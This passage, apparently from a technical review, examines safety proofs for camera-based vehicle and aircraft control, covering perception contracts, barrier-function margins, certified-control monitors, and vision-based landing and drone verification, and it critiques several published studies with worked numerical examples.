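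The final set has to fit inside four limits: 0.9 m of offset, 1 m/s of sideways velocity, 0.05 rad (2.9°) of heading and 0.3 rad/s of turning rate. It cannot include every state within those limits. At 30 m/s, a car at both the sideways-velocity and heading limits drifts outwards at 2.5 m/s. Decelerating sideways at 0.3 g, it needs 1.06 m to stop drifting, which exceeds the 0.9 m limit even if it starts at the lane centre. The set must therefore exclude this combination of sideways velocity and heading. Because the set is the same at all speeds, it must also exclude the combination at 15 m/s, where the car would need only 0.52 m.

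The model is also less accurate in the fastest case. A turning rate of 0.3 rad/s at 30 m/s means a sideways acceleration of 9 m/s², close to the limit of grip on a dry road. Near that limit, tyre force no longer grows in proportion to slip, so the linear equations overestimate it.

### What each controller assumes about the other

In the combined system, speed is a state variable with its own equation:

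dv/dt = (wheel force − air and rolling resistance)/m − u·r

The last term is the effect of cornering. It links the two halves of the car, as does the v in the lateral equations. Xu and colleagues cut both links with a pair of conditions that they call a contract, though it concerns speed and sideways motion, not percepts:

- Lane keeping assumes that v stays between 15 and 30 m/s, and guarantees that u and r stay within their limits.
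- Cruise control assumes that u·r never exceeds 0.3 m/s² in size, the product of those limits, and guarantees that v stays between 15 and 30 m/s.

The two guarantees can depend on each other without being circular because each guarantee for the next round relies only on the current round. If the speed and the sideways motion are within their limits in round t, the lane-keeping proof uses the speed in round t to show that the sideways motion is within its limits in round t + 1. The cruise-control proof uses the sideways motion in round t to show the same for the speed. Neither proof assumes anything about round t + 1, so if both limits hold at the start, they hold in every round. The argument would be circular if each guarantee read "safe as long as the other controller is always safe", because a car that breaks both limits at the same moment satisfies both statements. In continuous time,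 the barrier conditions replace the round-by-round argument by ruling out a first moment at which either limit fails.

The invariant for the whole car is then every combination of a safe lateral state and a safe longitudinal state. A year earlier, in 2015, *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design* had described this kind of set as a cross-product of local sets, within which engineers can design each controller independently. Xu and colleagues point out that this would let a carmaker buy the two controllers from different suppliers.

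Separating the two controllers reduces performance somewhat, because each has to allow for the other's worst case. Cruise control must keep a distance of at least 1.8 s of travel plus 0.1 m, which is 54.1 m at 30 m/s. It may brake at 0.25 g, and drag adds at least 0.10 m/s², but it has to subtract 0.3 m/s² for cornering, even on a straight road, which leaves about 2.25 m/s². Suppose a car approaches at 30 m/s while the car ahead travels at a steady 20 m/s. The gap shrinks faster than the required distance until the difference in speed falls to about 4 m/s, so braking has to start while the gap is still about 7.8 m longer than 54.1 m. Without the allowance for cornering, 5.7 m would be enough, so the coupling adds about two metres in this case.

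The lower speed limit is the weak point of the contract. The cruise-control barrier function enforces the following distance, but its published conditions omit the speed range and assume that the car ahead travels at 15 m/s or more. Yet in the model that car can brake at 0.25 g, which takes it from 22 to below 15 m/s in three seconds. Cruise control then has to slow down too to keep its distance, and below the lower limit the lane-keeping proof no longer applies. An upper speed limit is easy to add as another barrier condition, but a lower limit conflicts with the distance rule, so a complete proof needs a second lane-keeping set for low speeds and a safe handover between the two sets.

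Bends need a similar condition. Lane keeping assumes that the road turns at no more than 0.1 rad/s, but this rate is the speed divided by the bend's radius (v/R). The radius must therefore be at least 150 m at 15 m/s and at least 300 m at 30 m/s. The contract doesn't require cruise control to slow down for tighter bends. In an earlier case study, *Component based design of hybrid systems* (2014), one task of a combined steering and speed controller was to keep the centrifugal force comfortable.

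### Simulations and checks on real code

Xu and colleagues tested their controllers in CarSim, a vehicle simulator widely used in industry, whose car model is far more detailed than the one in the proof. The car started at 18 m/s, 65 m behind another car travelling at 17 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s. It reached the target within seven seconds, slowed for the car ahead, sped up again when it could and then settled at the other car's speed. The road's curvature changed abruptly three times, but the car's offset, heading, sideways velocity, turning rate and following distance stayed within their limits.

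The CarSim drive is useful evidence that the simple equations are close enough, because the proof doesn't cover CarSim's model. But it is a single drive with a target speed of 22 m/s, and more than half of the speed range covered by the proof is above that. The measurements came from the simulator. Apart from a preliminary trial on small robots, the group left physical tests and sensor errors to future work.

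*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), a recent successor, checks existing controllers instead of designing new ones. It again splits the task into cruise control and lane keeping, with a contract between them, and computes an invariant set for each. A model checker then analyses the controller's actual code, as CBMC did for the GEM, to see whether one step from any state in the set ends inside it. Checking one step is enough because the invariant set is precomputed, whereas earlier code checks followed the program over many steps and their running time generally grew exponentially with the number of steps.

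Nenchev and colleagues checked seven types of controller, each within minutes on an ordinary workstation. Some were neural networks, which they checked partly with a dedicated neural network verifier. These networks choose the steering or acceleration but do not interpret images, so the checks don't show whether a camera would give them the right inputs.

### What a camera would add to the proof

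The barrier condition for lane keeping involves y, θ, u, r, ω and v, but LaneNet estimates only the offset y and the heading θ. A gyroscope can measure the turning rate, and wheel sensors can measure the speed. The road's curvature would have to come from the camera or a map, and ordinary cars have no direct sensor for sideways velocity. A perception contract for this system would therefore have to limit the errors in curvature as well as in offset and heading, and the proof would need separate error bounds for the other sensors.

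Heading errors would again need the strictest limits at high speed. If a car points 0.05 rad outwards and the network underestimates this angle by one degree, the controller underestimates the sideways stopping distance by about 2 cm at 10 m/s and 22 cm at 30 m/s. The 22 cm error is about a quarter of the 0.9 m available.

The optimisation that corrects the steering makes matters worse because it changes the ordinary command as little as possible. Whenever it intervenes, the barrier condition therefore holds with no margin. Even a tiny error in the percept, if it is in the wrong direction, then produces a command that violates the condition in the car's true state. The proof must include a margin for a contract to tolerate any error at these moments.

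Xu and colleagues' construction offers a way to do this because its barrier condition also holds in a region around the safe set, where it pushes the car back in. If errors make dB/dt fall short of the required value by at most ε, the car can leave the original set but cannot go beyond B = −ε/γ, where the inward push equals the largest shortfall. A contract could accept every percept whose effect on dB/dt is at most ε at the current speed. Proving preservation would then require showing that the larger set still lies within the lane and within the region where the condition holds. Conformance tests would need images from a car moving at 15 to 30 m/s, on bends as well as straight roads, with the true offset, heading and curvature known for each image.

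## Controllers that allow for camera error while driving

A perception contract lists the acceptable percepts for each true state. A controller on the road has the reverse problem, because it receives the percept but not the true state. In designs from several research groups, the controller first uses the current percept to compute the set of states the car might be in. It then chooses a command that is safe for every state in that set, or for the riskiest of them.

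Suppose the GEM travels at 2.8 m/s and the network places it 1.0 m left of the centre line and parallel to it, with errors of at most 0.3 m and 3°. The car may then be 0.7 to 1.3 m from the line. Given the network's estimate, the Stanley controller steers 9.1° to the right. It would steer 14.8° for the worst case, in which the car is 1.3 m from the line and points 3° to the left. This sharper angle does no harm if the car is actually 0.7 m from the line and already points 3° to the right, because the car moves only 4 cm towards the line in that round.

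Choosing a command for the worst case works here because one possible state is the worst in every respect. It would fail in a lane so narrow that the vehicle's possible positions reach both edges. The vehicle would need to steer right from the leftmost position and left from the rightmost, so no command would be safe for both.

### Steering for the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues apply the idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2026, but a copy was on Miao's website by 2024. LaneNet detects the lane, and YOLO, a widely used object detector, finds the vehicle ahead. Together with a depth camera, the two detectors produce a percept z of three numbers: heading error, offset and distance to the vehicle ahead.

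The set of possible states is the preimage of the contract M, meaning every state for which M accepts the current percept:

M⁻¹(z) = { x : z ∈ M(x) }

If the network conforms to M, the preimage always contains the true state, because the percept produced in that state lies in M(x).

Miao and colleagues consider the preimage too complex to compute directly, so they approximate it with a Bayesian neural network. Each weight in this network is a probability distribution, and every query draws new weights. Repeating a query with the same percept therefore gives a set of slightly different states, which serves as the preimage. They train the network on 5,000 pairs of percept and true state from three hours of simulated driving on three roads in 20 kinds of weather.

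The learned cloud describes which states tended to go with a percept in the training data. Unlike the GEM's contracts, it comes with no proof of preservation. The safety argument relies on a risk function J, which must rank states so that any command that keeps a riskier state inside the invariant also keeps every less risky state inside it. The controller picks the riskiest of the cloud's states that lie in the invariant and acts as if a perfect sensor had reported that state. If the controller is safe under perfect perception, its command is safe for the chosen state, and by the definition of J it is also safe for the true state if the chosen state is at least as risky. The cloud can therefore miss the true state, as long as it contains a state in the invariant that is at least as risky.

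In the study, J is the largest of three terms: 0.2 divided by the angle left before the car is perpendicular to the lane, 0.4 divided by the remaining distance to the lane edge (the offset term), and 0.4 divided by the clear distance to the vehicle ahead. With distances in metres and angles in radians, the offset term dominates. On a lane 4 m wide, it is at least 0.2, even for a centred car, and the distance term exceeds 0.2 only when the vehicle ahead is less than 2 m away. At normal following distances, the rule therefore picks the state with the largest offset, regardless of its following distance.

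Speed plays no part in the ranking. Miao and colleagues list all the weights in the copy on Miao's website, and those for the car's own speed and the leader's speed are both zero. But which state is riskier can depend on speed. For example, suppose one car is 1.2 m out and parallel to the lane, and a second is 1.0 m out and points 4° outwards. With sideways braking of 0.3 g, the second car stops its drift 0.92 m from the edge at 10 m/s, so the first car, at 0.8 m, is in more danger. At 30 m/s, the second car stops its drift only 0.26 m from the edge and is in more danger, but the rule ranks the first car as riskier at both speeds.

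The same problem arises with the vehicle ahead. If offsets and headings are equal, J can never rank following at 30 m while closing at 15 m/s as riskier than following at 29 m with matched speeds, even though it is more dangerous. Only the controller accounts for speed. It holds a constant speed and brakes hard when a formula for safe following distances requires it.

### What happened in the 45 unsafe scenarios

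Miao and colleagues combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the networks' percepts, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45, with fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The 12 remaining failures are unevenly distributed:

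| Steering controller | Left bend | Right bend | Straight road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Stanley, modified | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

According to the study, the failures happened because the cloud sometimes missed the true state. The logs of all 12 failed drives contain such misses, but this can't be the whole explanation. On new test data, the cloud missed the true state 8.8% of the time, so successful drives probably contained misses too. All three controllers also had the same networks, roads and weather, and one of them never failed. The controllers must differ either in how often they bring the car into states where the cloud is wrong or in how well they recover afterwards, but the study doesn't separate these two effects.

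In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2% longer. In clear weather, where it needed no correction, it still took 2.6% longer. A likely reason is that the Bayesian network receives only the three numbers in the percept, not the image, so it gives the same cloud for the same percept in any weather.

Completion time is also a weak measure of how much the correction interferes, because a car can swerve without losing time. In the one steering record that Miao and colleagues show, the corrected car steers much like one with perfect perception until the bend tightens slightly, when the cloud widens and the car steers hard.

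### A quadcopter that looks again

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests a similar idea on a real quadcopter. A motion-capture system provides the aircraft's position, but the aircraft has to find a landing pad with its camera. Most of the perception error arises because the camera image is slightly older than the position reading, so the estimate of the pad's location is wrong when the aircraft is moving.

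An inverse perception contract maps a percept to a set that should contain the true value. A small neural network outputs this set as an ellipsoid around the likely position of the pad. Training penalizes the network when the true position lies outside the ellipsoid, and adds a penalty that grows with the ellipsoid's volume. Unlike the Bayesian network for the car, this network also takes the vehicle's state as input, including its velocity. It can therefore learn to output larger ellipsoids when the aircraft flies faster, which is necessary because a timing error causes a larger position error at higher speed.

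If the ellipsoid fits in a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies closer and takes another picture. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that acted on its first percept failed in nine. With ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate is above 74% at 95% confidence.

The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of test measurements. (A rate that low requires more than 500 measurements, although the paper mentions about 300.) When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, which made the images older, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. They had fitted the inverse contract to the errors of one camera set-up, and it gave no warning when the set-up changed.

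The paper also proves an upper bound on the miss rate, but the bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to training samples. The network has about 10,900 parameters and was trained on 5,000 samples, so the bound exceeds 100% unless the network's output barely depends on its parameters. The evidence for the low miss rate therefore comes from the tests.

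### Fast bends with a single camera

A car in a bend has to keep steering, whereas a quadcopter can hover and take another picture. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) presents a controller for this case that measures only offset and heading, both from one camera. The controller uses linear equations with tyre forces, like those of Xu and colleagues, and plans 30 steps of 0.01 s ahead, which is 6 m of road at 20 m/s.

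The controller treats a bend as an unknown disturbance. Its basic equations describe a straight road, so on a left-hand bend the car repeatedly ends up further right than they predict. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, estimates the constant sideways push that would explain the difference. The controller then searches for the steady steering angle that cancels this push with the car centred. In a numerical test with two tight bends, a controller without this correction left the car about 0.5 m off centre, while Lee's kept it within about 2 cm. Lee's controller uses the camera's estimate of curvature only to select limits from a precomputed table.

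Lee ran the tests with images in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, on two tracks not used to train the vision network. The car completed a lap of each at a constant 20 m/s (72 km/h). Lee also computed the controller's limits for 21.1 m/s. The sideways push of a bend grows roughly with v², so this increase in speed makes the disturbance about 12% larger and leaves less room for planned manoeuvres. The calculations treat each speed separately and don't cover changes of speed.

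The bends are unrealistically tight for these speeds. Track A has a maximum curvature of about 0.06 per metre, or a radius of 17 m. Following that curve at 20 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 24 m/s². Ordinary tyres with a friction coefficient of 1.0 provide about 9.8 m/s², enough to take it at 13 m/s. Either the simulated tyres grip far better than real ones, or the tightest stretches are so short that the car didn't have to follow them exactly. The numerical test requires 32 m/s², which the linear equations allow because they don't limit grip.

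To measure perception error, Lee added artificial noise that changed each offset and heading by a random percentage. Lee scored each noise level by dividing it by the average error in the estimated curvature, and took the level with the highest score as the network's own uncertainty. This uncertainty was 1.5% on track A and 1.3% on track B. On the grippiest surface, the car left its lane once the noise reached 2.0% on track A and 2.3% on track B. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it left its lane at 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively.

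A perception contract could not use these percentages as error bounds. The score is calculated without comparing the network's offset or heading with the ground truth, although a simulator provides both. The peak depends on both the size of the network's error and how quickly added noise disrupts the curvature estimate. The noise is also proportional to the offset, so 1.5% noise is 1.5 mm at an offset of 10 cm and zero when the car is centred, while a real network can misplace a centred car by many centimetres for several images in a row. The car may fail at such small noise because the filter has to infer sideways velocity from changes in position. At 40 images per second, a jitter of 1 mm between images looks like a drift of 4 cm/s.

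Lee proves that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step, and that the planning cost stays bounded when the bend changes. Both proofs assume that disturbances are bounded and that a steady target exists. Neither property implies that a car steered by this vision network stays in its lane.

The program also does not fully match the proofs. The proofs require limits on the final planned state, but two standard solvers found no solution when Lee imposed them. Lee's own solver returned an answer, but it replaces strict limits with steep penalties, so the answer may exceed those limits. The controller keeps a safety margin for sideways velocity and turning rate, but none for the offset, whose limit of 2.0 m is the edge of the lane.

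### A margin for the largest possible error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, include the perception error in the safety condition itself. They start from the barrier condition dB/dt ≥ −γ·B, which keeps the car in the safe set. The rate dB/dt has two parts: P(x), the change that happens without any command, and Q(x)·u, the effect of the command u. The car is therefore safe if, in its true state x,

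P(x) + Q(x)·u + γ·B(x) ≥ 0

The controller knows only an estimate x̂, which differs from x by at most ε. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes P, Q and γ·B by at most LP, LQ and LB. In the true state, P and γ·B can then be lower than in the estimated state by at most ε·LP and ε·LB, and the effect of the command can be lower by at most ε·LQ·|u|. A command is therefore safe if it satisfies

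P(x̂) + Q(x̂)·u + γ·B(x̂) ≥ ε·(LP + LB + LQ·|u|)

The right-hand side is the margin. It is zero for a perfect sensor and grows in proportion to the error bound. It also grows with the size of the command, because the strength of the command's effect is uncertain.

Sometimes no command satisfies this condition. A command of size |u| adds at most |Q(x̂)|·|u| to the left-hand side and adds ε·LQ·|u| to the margin on the right. When |Q(x̂)| is no greater than ε·LQ, no command does better than u = 0, so if u = 0 fails the condition, every other command does too. Limits on steering create more states where no command works.

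The stopping-distance barrier from the previous section shows how this depends on speed. If w is the outward speed and a is the braking rate of 0.3 g, then B is the distance left before the 0.9 m limit minus w²/(2a), P = −w and Q = w/a. When the car appears parallel to the lane, w and Q are zero, so steering cannot raise B at that instant.

Suppose the offset error is at most 0.1 m and the heading error at most 1°. At speed v, the heading error becomes an error of 0.0175·v in the sideways speed. Combining the two errors as the root of the sum of their squares gives ε. With γ = 2 per second, the condition requires B(x̂) to be at least about 2ε:

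| Forward speed | ε | Room required | Largest apparent offset with a safe command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.20 | 0.40 m | 0.50 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.72 m | 0.18 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.53 | 1.06 m | None |

At 30 m/s, the condition rejects every command even for a car that appears to be exactly in the centre, although driving straight on would be safe. In the worst case, the car is 0.1 m off centre and drifts outwards at 0.52 m/s. B is then still 0.75 m and falls at 0.52 m/s, which is less than the 1.5 m/s the original condition allows.

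The simplified condition is so strict because it adds three worst cases that can't all occur in the same state and treats offset and sideways speed as one error. Dean and colleagues also state the exact requirement, that one command be safe for every possible state, but note that it is hard to verify and may not fit into a fast optimisation. Their simplified version remains a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably.

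When no solution exists, engineers often let the program violate the condition, with a large penalty for doing so. The program then always returns a command, but a command that violates the condition has no safety guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that each measurement uniquely determines the state and depends only on the state. A still image contains no information about speed, so speed would have to come from another sensor. Weather changes the image without changing the car's state, so the proof covers changes in weather only if the error bound holds in all weather conditions.

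In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) criticise fixed worst-case bounds because they make a controller overcautious wherever the sensor works well. (Dean and colleagues' theorem lets ε vary from one measurement to the next, but each value must still be a worst case.) Walia and colleagues' controller instead tracks a probability distribution over the car's state. Its margin is a multiple of the standard deviation in the direction of danger (about 2.06 for a risk level of 5%), so it shrinks when the estimate is good and grows when the estimate is poor.

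Walia and colleagues tested a controller that assumes noise grows with the measured quantity. A typical error of 5% in the distance to an obstacle, for example, is 0.5 m at 10 m and 2.5 m at 50 m. In two simple simulations, they found this controller both safer and less cautious than one that assumes constant noise.

The guarantee is weaker, because it holds only with a chosen probability and only if the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one measurement to the next. If a network misreads the same road markings for two seconds, its errors are not independent. The noise model also doesn't cover blur at high speed, because it ties the error in each quantity to the size of that quantity, so heading noise grows with the heading and not with the speed v.

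### Evidence that a small program can check

All these controllers rely on error estimates from past data, which may be wrong for the road ahead. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose an architecture that checks the perception result in each round. The main system, which includes the neural networks, proposes an action and attaches a certificate containing selected sensor data as evidence that the action is safe. A small separate program, the monitor, checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. The monitor can be simple even though finding the evidence may take complex software. The sensors sign their data so that the main system can't alter it.

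The group's main example is detecting obstacles with a laser scanner (LiDAR). To keep driving, the main system must give the monitor a certificate made up of laser points that cover the lane ahead, with no large gaps between them and each at least the stopping distance away. Each point proves that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything, so any obstacle closer than the stopping distance must be small enough to fit between the points. The main system may leave out reflections from snowflakes, but if it also leaves out those from a fallen branch, a gap appears and the monitor rejects the certificate. Both cases worked in tests on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches.

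The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification, and used the solver Z3 to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The proof does not cover the sensors, the low-level controls or the actuators, which have to be trusted. The experimental version omitted the signatures.

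The monitor uses the car's speed to calculate its stopping distance. The model car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always assumed the maximum speed. Jackson and colleagues call the extension to other speeds straightforward. It is easy to code, but the certificate guarantees less as speed rises, because the scanner's rows are farther apart at longer stopping distances. If the rows are 2° apart and the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², the gap between them is 23 cm at the stopping distance for 10 m/s and 2.1 m at the stopping distance for 30 m/s. A low obstacle could lie unseen in that gap.

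For lane following, the certificate contains the camera image, the proposed left and right lane lines, the transformation between the image and an overhead view, and brightness thresholds. The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, for example 12 feet (3.7 m) on an American motorway. It then looks for bright areas and edges in the image and checks that the best match for each line lies where the main system placed it. Jackson and colleagues tested this on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, including a rainy night. The monitor caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Errors that brief can still matter, because at 30 m/s a heading error of 1° moves a car 1.6 m sideways in three seconds.

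The group had not formally verified the lane monitor when it published the paper. It is harder to say what a proof should establish for this monitor than for one that uses laser data, because a laser point is direct evidence of free space, while two parallel bright lines may be old markings or sealed cracks in the asphalt. The transformation and the thresholds also come from the main system, which the monitor is not supposed to trust. If the transformation is wrong, a strip 5 m wide can appear to have the correct width. A further version adds laser data to check that the lines lie on the ground.

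The monitor checks each image separately, so it can reject the certificate for a correct lane when a truck briefly hides the markings. Jackson and colleagues concede that these false alarms matter more when the intervention is itself risky, such as sudden braking on a motorway.

For a safety proof like the GEM's, the lane monitor would have to guarantee that any pair of lines it accepts is within a known distance and angle of the true lane. The car could then check conformance in each image without the ground truth. The published tests compare the proposed lines with bright marks in the image, which does not establish such a limit.

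## Landing an aircraft by camera

A fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so it can't slow down and stop when its camera fails, as a car can. Close to the runway, it has to land or climb away and try again. Its motion is also harder to describe than that of a car in a lane. The Illinois group's 2023 preprint on aircraft and drones uses six state variables for a landing aircraft (three for position, plus heading, pitch and speed) and twelve for a drone.

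The grids used for the GEM don't scale to six dimensions. Ten intervals in each would make a million cells and, at 300 images per cell, require 300 million images. The group therefore fits one contract to the whole region around the approach path and checks only the states the aircraft can reach from a small starting box.

The landing system, AutoLand, is meant for airports without expensive instrument landing equipment. A neural network called U-Net finds key points on the runway in the camera image. A standard geometric algorithm then computes the aircraft's position, heading and pitch from the known locations of those points. The reference path starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3°, with a constant speed of 10 m/s. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink as it approaches the runway, and it must abort the landing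 if it leaves them.

### Splitting states and removing light conditions

The algorithm, DaRePC (for "data and requirement guided perception contract"), starts with a set of starting states, a range of environments and one nominal environment in which the system is known to land safely from at least one state. It then works as follows:

1. It draws random states and environments, renders the images and records the percepts. Regression gives the typical percept for each state, and a second regression gives a radius that contains a chosen share of the percepts. Together they form the contract.
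2. It computes a set that contains every state the aircraft can reach at each moment if all its percepts satisfy the contract.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, this group of starting states is safe. If it lies completely outside a box at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample.
4. If the reachable set is partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states into two groups, removes environments in which the percepts are far from the ground truth, fits a new contract and tries again.

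Here the data determine the radius first, and the proof then shows whether the aircraft can tolerate errors of that size. The GEM's ball contracts use the opposite order.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed, n = −ln δ/(2ε²), where δ is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion and ε is the gap between measured and true conformance. For a target conformance of 90% with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500 samples, of which at least 91% must satisfy the contract. The group used 40,000. The formula holds only for a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. This may make little difference with so many samples, but a separate test set would remove the doubt.

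The preprint also proves that the algorithm always ends with either a safe set of environments or a real counterexample. The proof assumes that the network always conforms, that the system is safe or unsafe by some margin, and that the contract narrows to the network's actual output as the environments shrink towards the nominal one. This last assumption is why the removal step has to keep at least one nominal environment, as Mitra and colleagues explain in their survey. The theorem sets no minimum size for the final set, so a successful run may certify the system for little more than the nominal light.

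Once a group of starting states passes, the published algorithm doesn't check it again, although later rounds change the contract. The earlier result still holds only if each new contract lies inside the old one, which regression doesn't guarantee. The contracts did nest this way in a separate test with 80,000 samples. Measured conformance rose from 85.9% to 87.5% after three rounds of removal, which left 71,215 samples, and to 89.1% after six, which left 62,638. Checking every group again under the final contract would close the gap in the procedure.

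### Low sun and glare

The experiment varied the strength of the simulator's ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 rad. The starting box was 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, with headings within 0.06° of the runway's direction. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of light conditions for which the reachable states stay inside the boxes, with 92.4% of the samples satisfying the contract.

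It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch near nominal brightness (0.95 to 1.1) with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 rad, where glare makes the runway so bright that the network can't find the key points. At the same sun angles, perception works well in dimmer ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the missing light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this interaction.

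The group then simulated landings with the real perception code:

| Conditions | Simulated landings | Left the safe boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the certified set | 30 | 0 |
| Among the removed conditions | 10 | 8 |
| Reported counterexample from a larger starting box | 30 | 30 |

The larger starting box allowed heights from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m. The algorithm split the starting states five times and removed environments eight times before isolating a region from which the aircraft fails. The 30 failures in that region are good evidence that the counterexample is real and not caused by an overly cautious calculation.

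In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 percepts satisfied the contract. That leaves about 14 violations per landing, and the safety proof holds only if there are none. One of the 30 flights left the computed reachable set but stayed inside the boxes. The controller evidently corrects most isolated errors, but the proof does not account for this.

All 30 landings succeeded, which gives 95% confidence that the success rate under these conditions is above 90%. The target for large passenger aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The 30 approaches, at 230 seconds each, total less than two hours. Demonstrating that target through flight testing alone, at the same confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure.

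### A drone that flies through gates

The second system is a custom-made quadcopter that follows a path through a series of gates. The group built a photorealistic 3D model of its laboratory in which it could vary fog and light. The drone locates itself with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the drone's position, moves them according to the equations of motion, and favours the ones that best match the camera image. The filter estimates position and heading, while other onboard sensors measure roll and pitch.

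Because perception was much more erratic than in AutoLand, the group lowered the conformance target to 70%, with ε = 2% and δ = 1%, which requires 5,756 samples. After 23 rounds, the algorithm certified a roughly ball-shaped set of conditions around clear air and bright light, with a measured conformance of 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights inside that set succeeded, and 93.6% of their percepts satisfied the contract. Of the 20 flights outside the set, 19 failed.

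The boundary is thus informative, but a contract that may exclude more than a quarter of the percepts is a weak basis for a safety proof. The particle filter is also a problem because its output depends on earlier images as well as the current state, while a contract defines acceptable percepts by the current state alone. The group acknowledged that the shape of the path affects the filter, especially in rapid turns, and sampled its data along the planned path, so the measured conformance applies to that path.

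### Requiring the error to shrink

Staying inside a sequence of boxes is a guarantee for one landing of limited duration. The Lyapunov perception contracts of Li and colleagues are meant to guarantee that the aircraft converges to a target set around its reference path. Engineers usually have the falling error function that this requires, called a Lyapunov function, from designing the controller for perfect perception. For AutoLand it is

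V = ½·r² + 5·[(1 − cos α) + (1 − cos β) + (1 − cos ψ)]

where r is the distance in metres between the aircraft and its moving reference point, and α, β and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and heading. The target set is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps r at 3.6 m or less, a limit that Li and colleagues attribute to the US Federal Aviation Administration.

To find the error that the controller can tolerate, one substitutes the control law into the rate of change of V. If only the heading is off, this gives

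dV/dt = −κ·q·(q + e_q) − 25·sin²ψ − v·e_s·sin ψ

q is the distance by which the aircraft lags behind its reference point, κ is a positive gain and v is the reference speed. The perception errors are e_q for the lag and e_s for the sideways position. The first term lowers V as long as e_q doesn't make a lagging aircraft appear to be ahead, or one that is ahead appear to lag. If the lag is zero, V falls whenever |e_s| is less than 25·|sin ψ|/v. This limit falls as 1/v, as it does for the GEM at the edge of its band. For a heading error ψ of 10°, the limit is 0.43 m at 10 m/s and 0.14 m at 30 m/s.

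Li and colleagues' program fits a contract to data in the same way as the 2023 algorithm, then divides the states into small cells. For each cell, a tool called CROWN computes an upper bound on dV/dt over all the percepts the contract allows. If the bound is negative everywhere outside the target set, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program removes environments and starts again. It doesn't have to compute reachable sets or split the starting states.

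Li and colleagues ran the program on two sets of images. The first came from the same simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as before. The second came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1.0 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. They report that the program found a contract for each set and conditions under which the system is stable. These conditions form irregular regions, with unsafe combinations between safe ones. If the sun comes out from behind a cloud during the approach, the aircraft may pass through an unsafe combination between two safe ones.

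The published formulas guarantee less than "stability" suggests, because the proof requires dV/dt to be negative and it can be zero even with perfect perception. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m to one side of its reference point, with no lag and no error in its angles. In the model it can only move in the direction of its nose, so its distance from the reference point doesn't shrink until it has turned, and dV/dt is initially zero. V starts to fall as soon as the aircraft turns, and control theory has other theorems for such cases, but the proof's strict condition can't hold in any region that includes this state.

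The required rate is also very low. Outside the target set, V only has to fall by 0.001 per second, or 0.23 over a 230-second approach. An aircraft 3.66 m from its reference point would be certain to get within 3.6 m by touchdown, but one 4 m away might not. The target set also includes an aircraft exactly at its reference point with a heading error of 107°. The real controller surely does much better, but a certificate for landing would need a faster guaranteed rate and a separate limit on heading.

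### Does the guarantee hold at another approach speed?

None of these guarantees carries over to a different approach speed without new calculations. The three models treat speed differently:

| Study | Speed in the model | What the guarantee covers | What a new approach speed requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 2023 | A state that the controller slowly adjusts towards 10 m/s | Flights that start at 9.99 to 10.01 m/s | New reachable sets |
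| Landing, 2025 | A command that takes effect at once | A reference speed of 10 m/s | A new check of V |
| Drone, 2023 | Three of the twelve states | Flights that start at rest and follow one planned path | New data and new reachable sets |

The controller in the 2023 landing model corrects speed very slowly. With its published gains, an aircraft that starts at 12 m/s instead of 10 m/s is about 180 m ahead of its reference point after three minutes. Each safe box applies to a particular moment, so such an aircraft could leave the boxes even if it flew exactly along the glide path. The published equations also appear to contain two misprints, one of which makes the rate of descent independent of speed. Anyone repeating the proof at another speed would have to correct them first.

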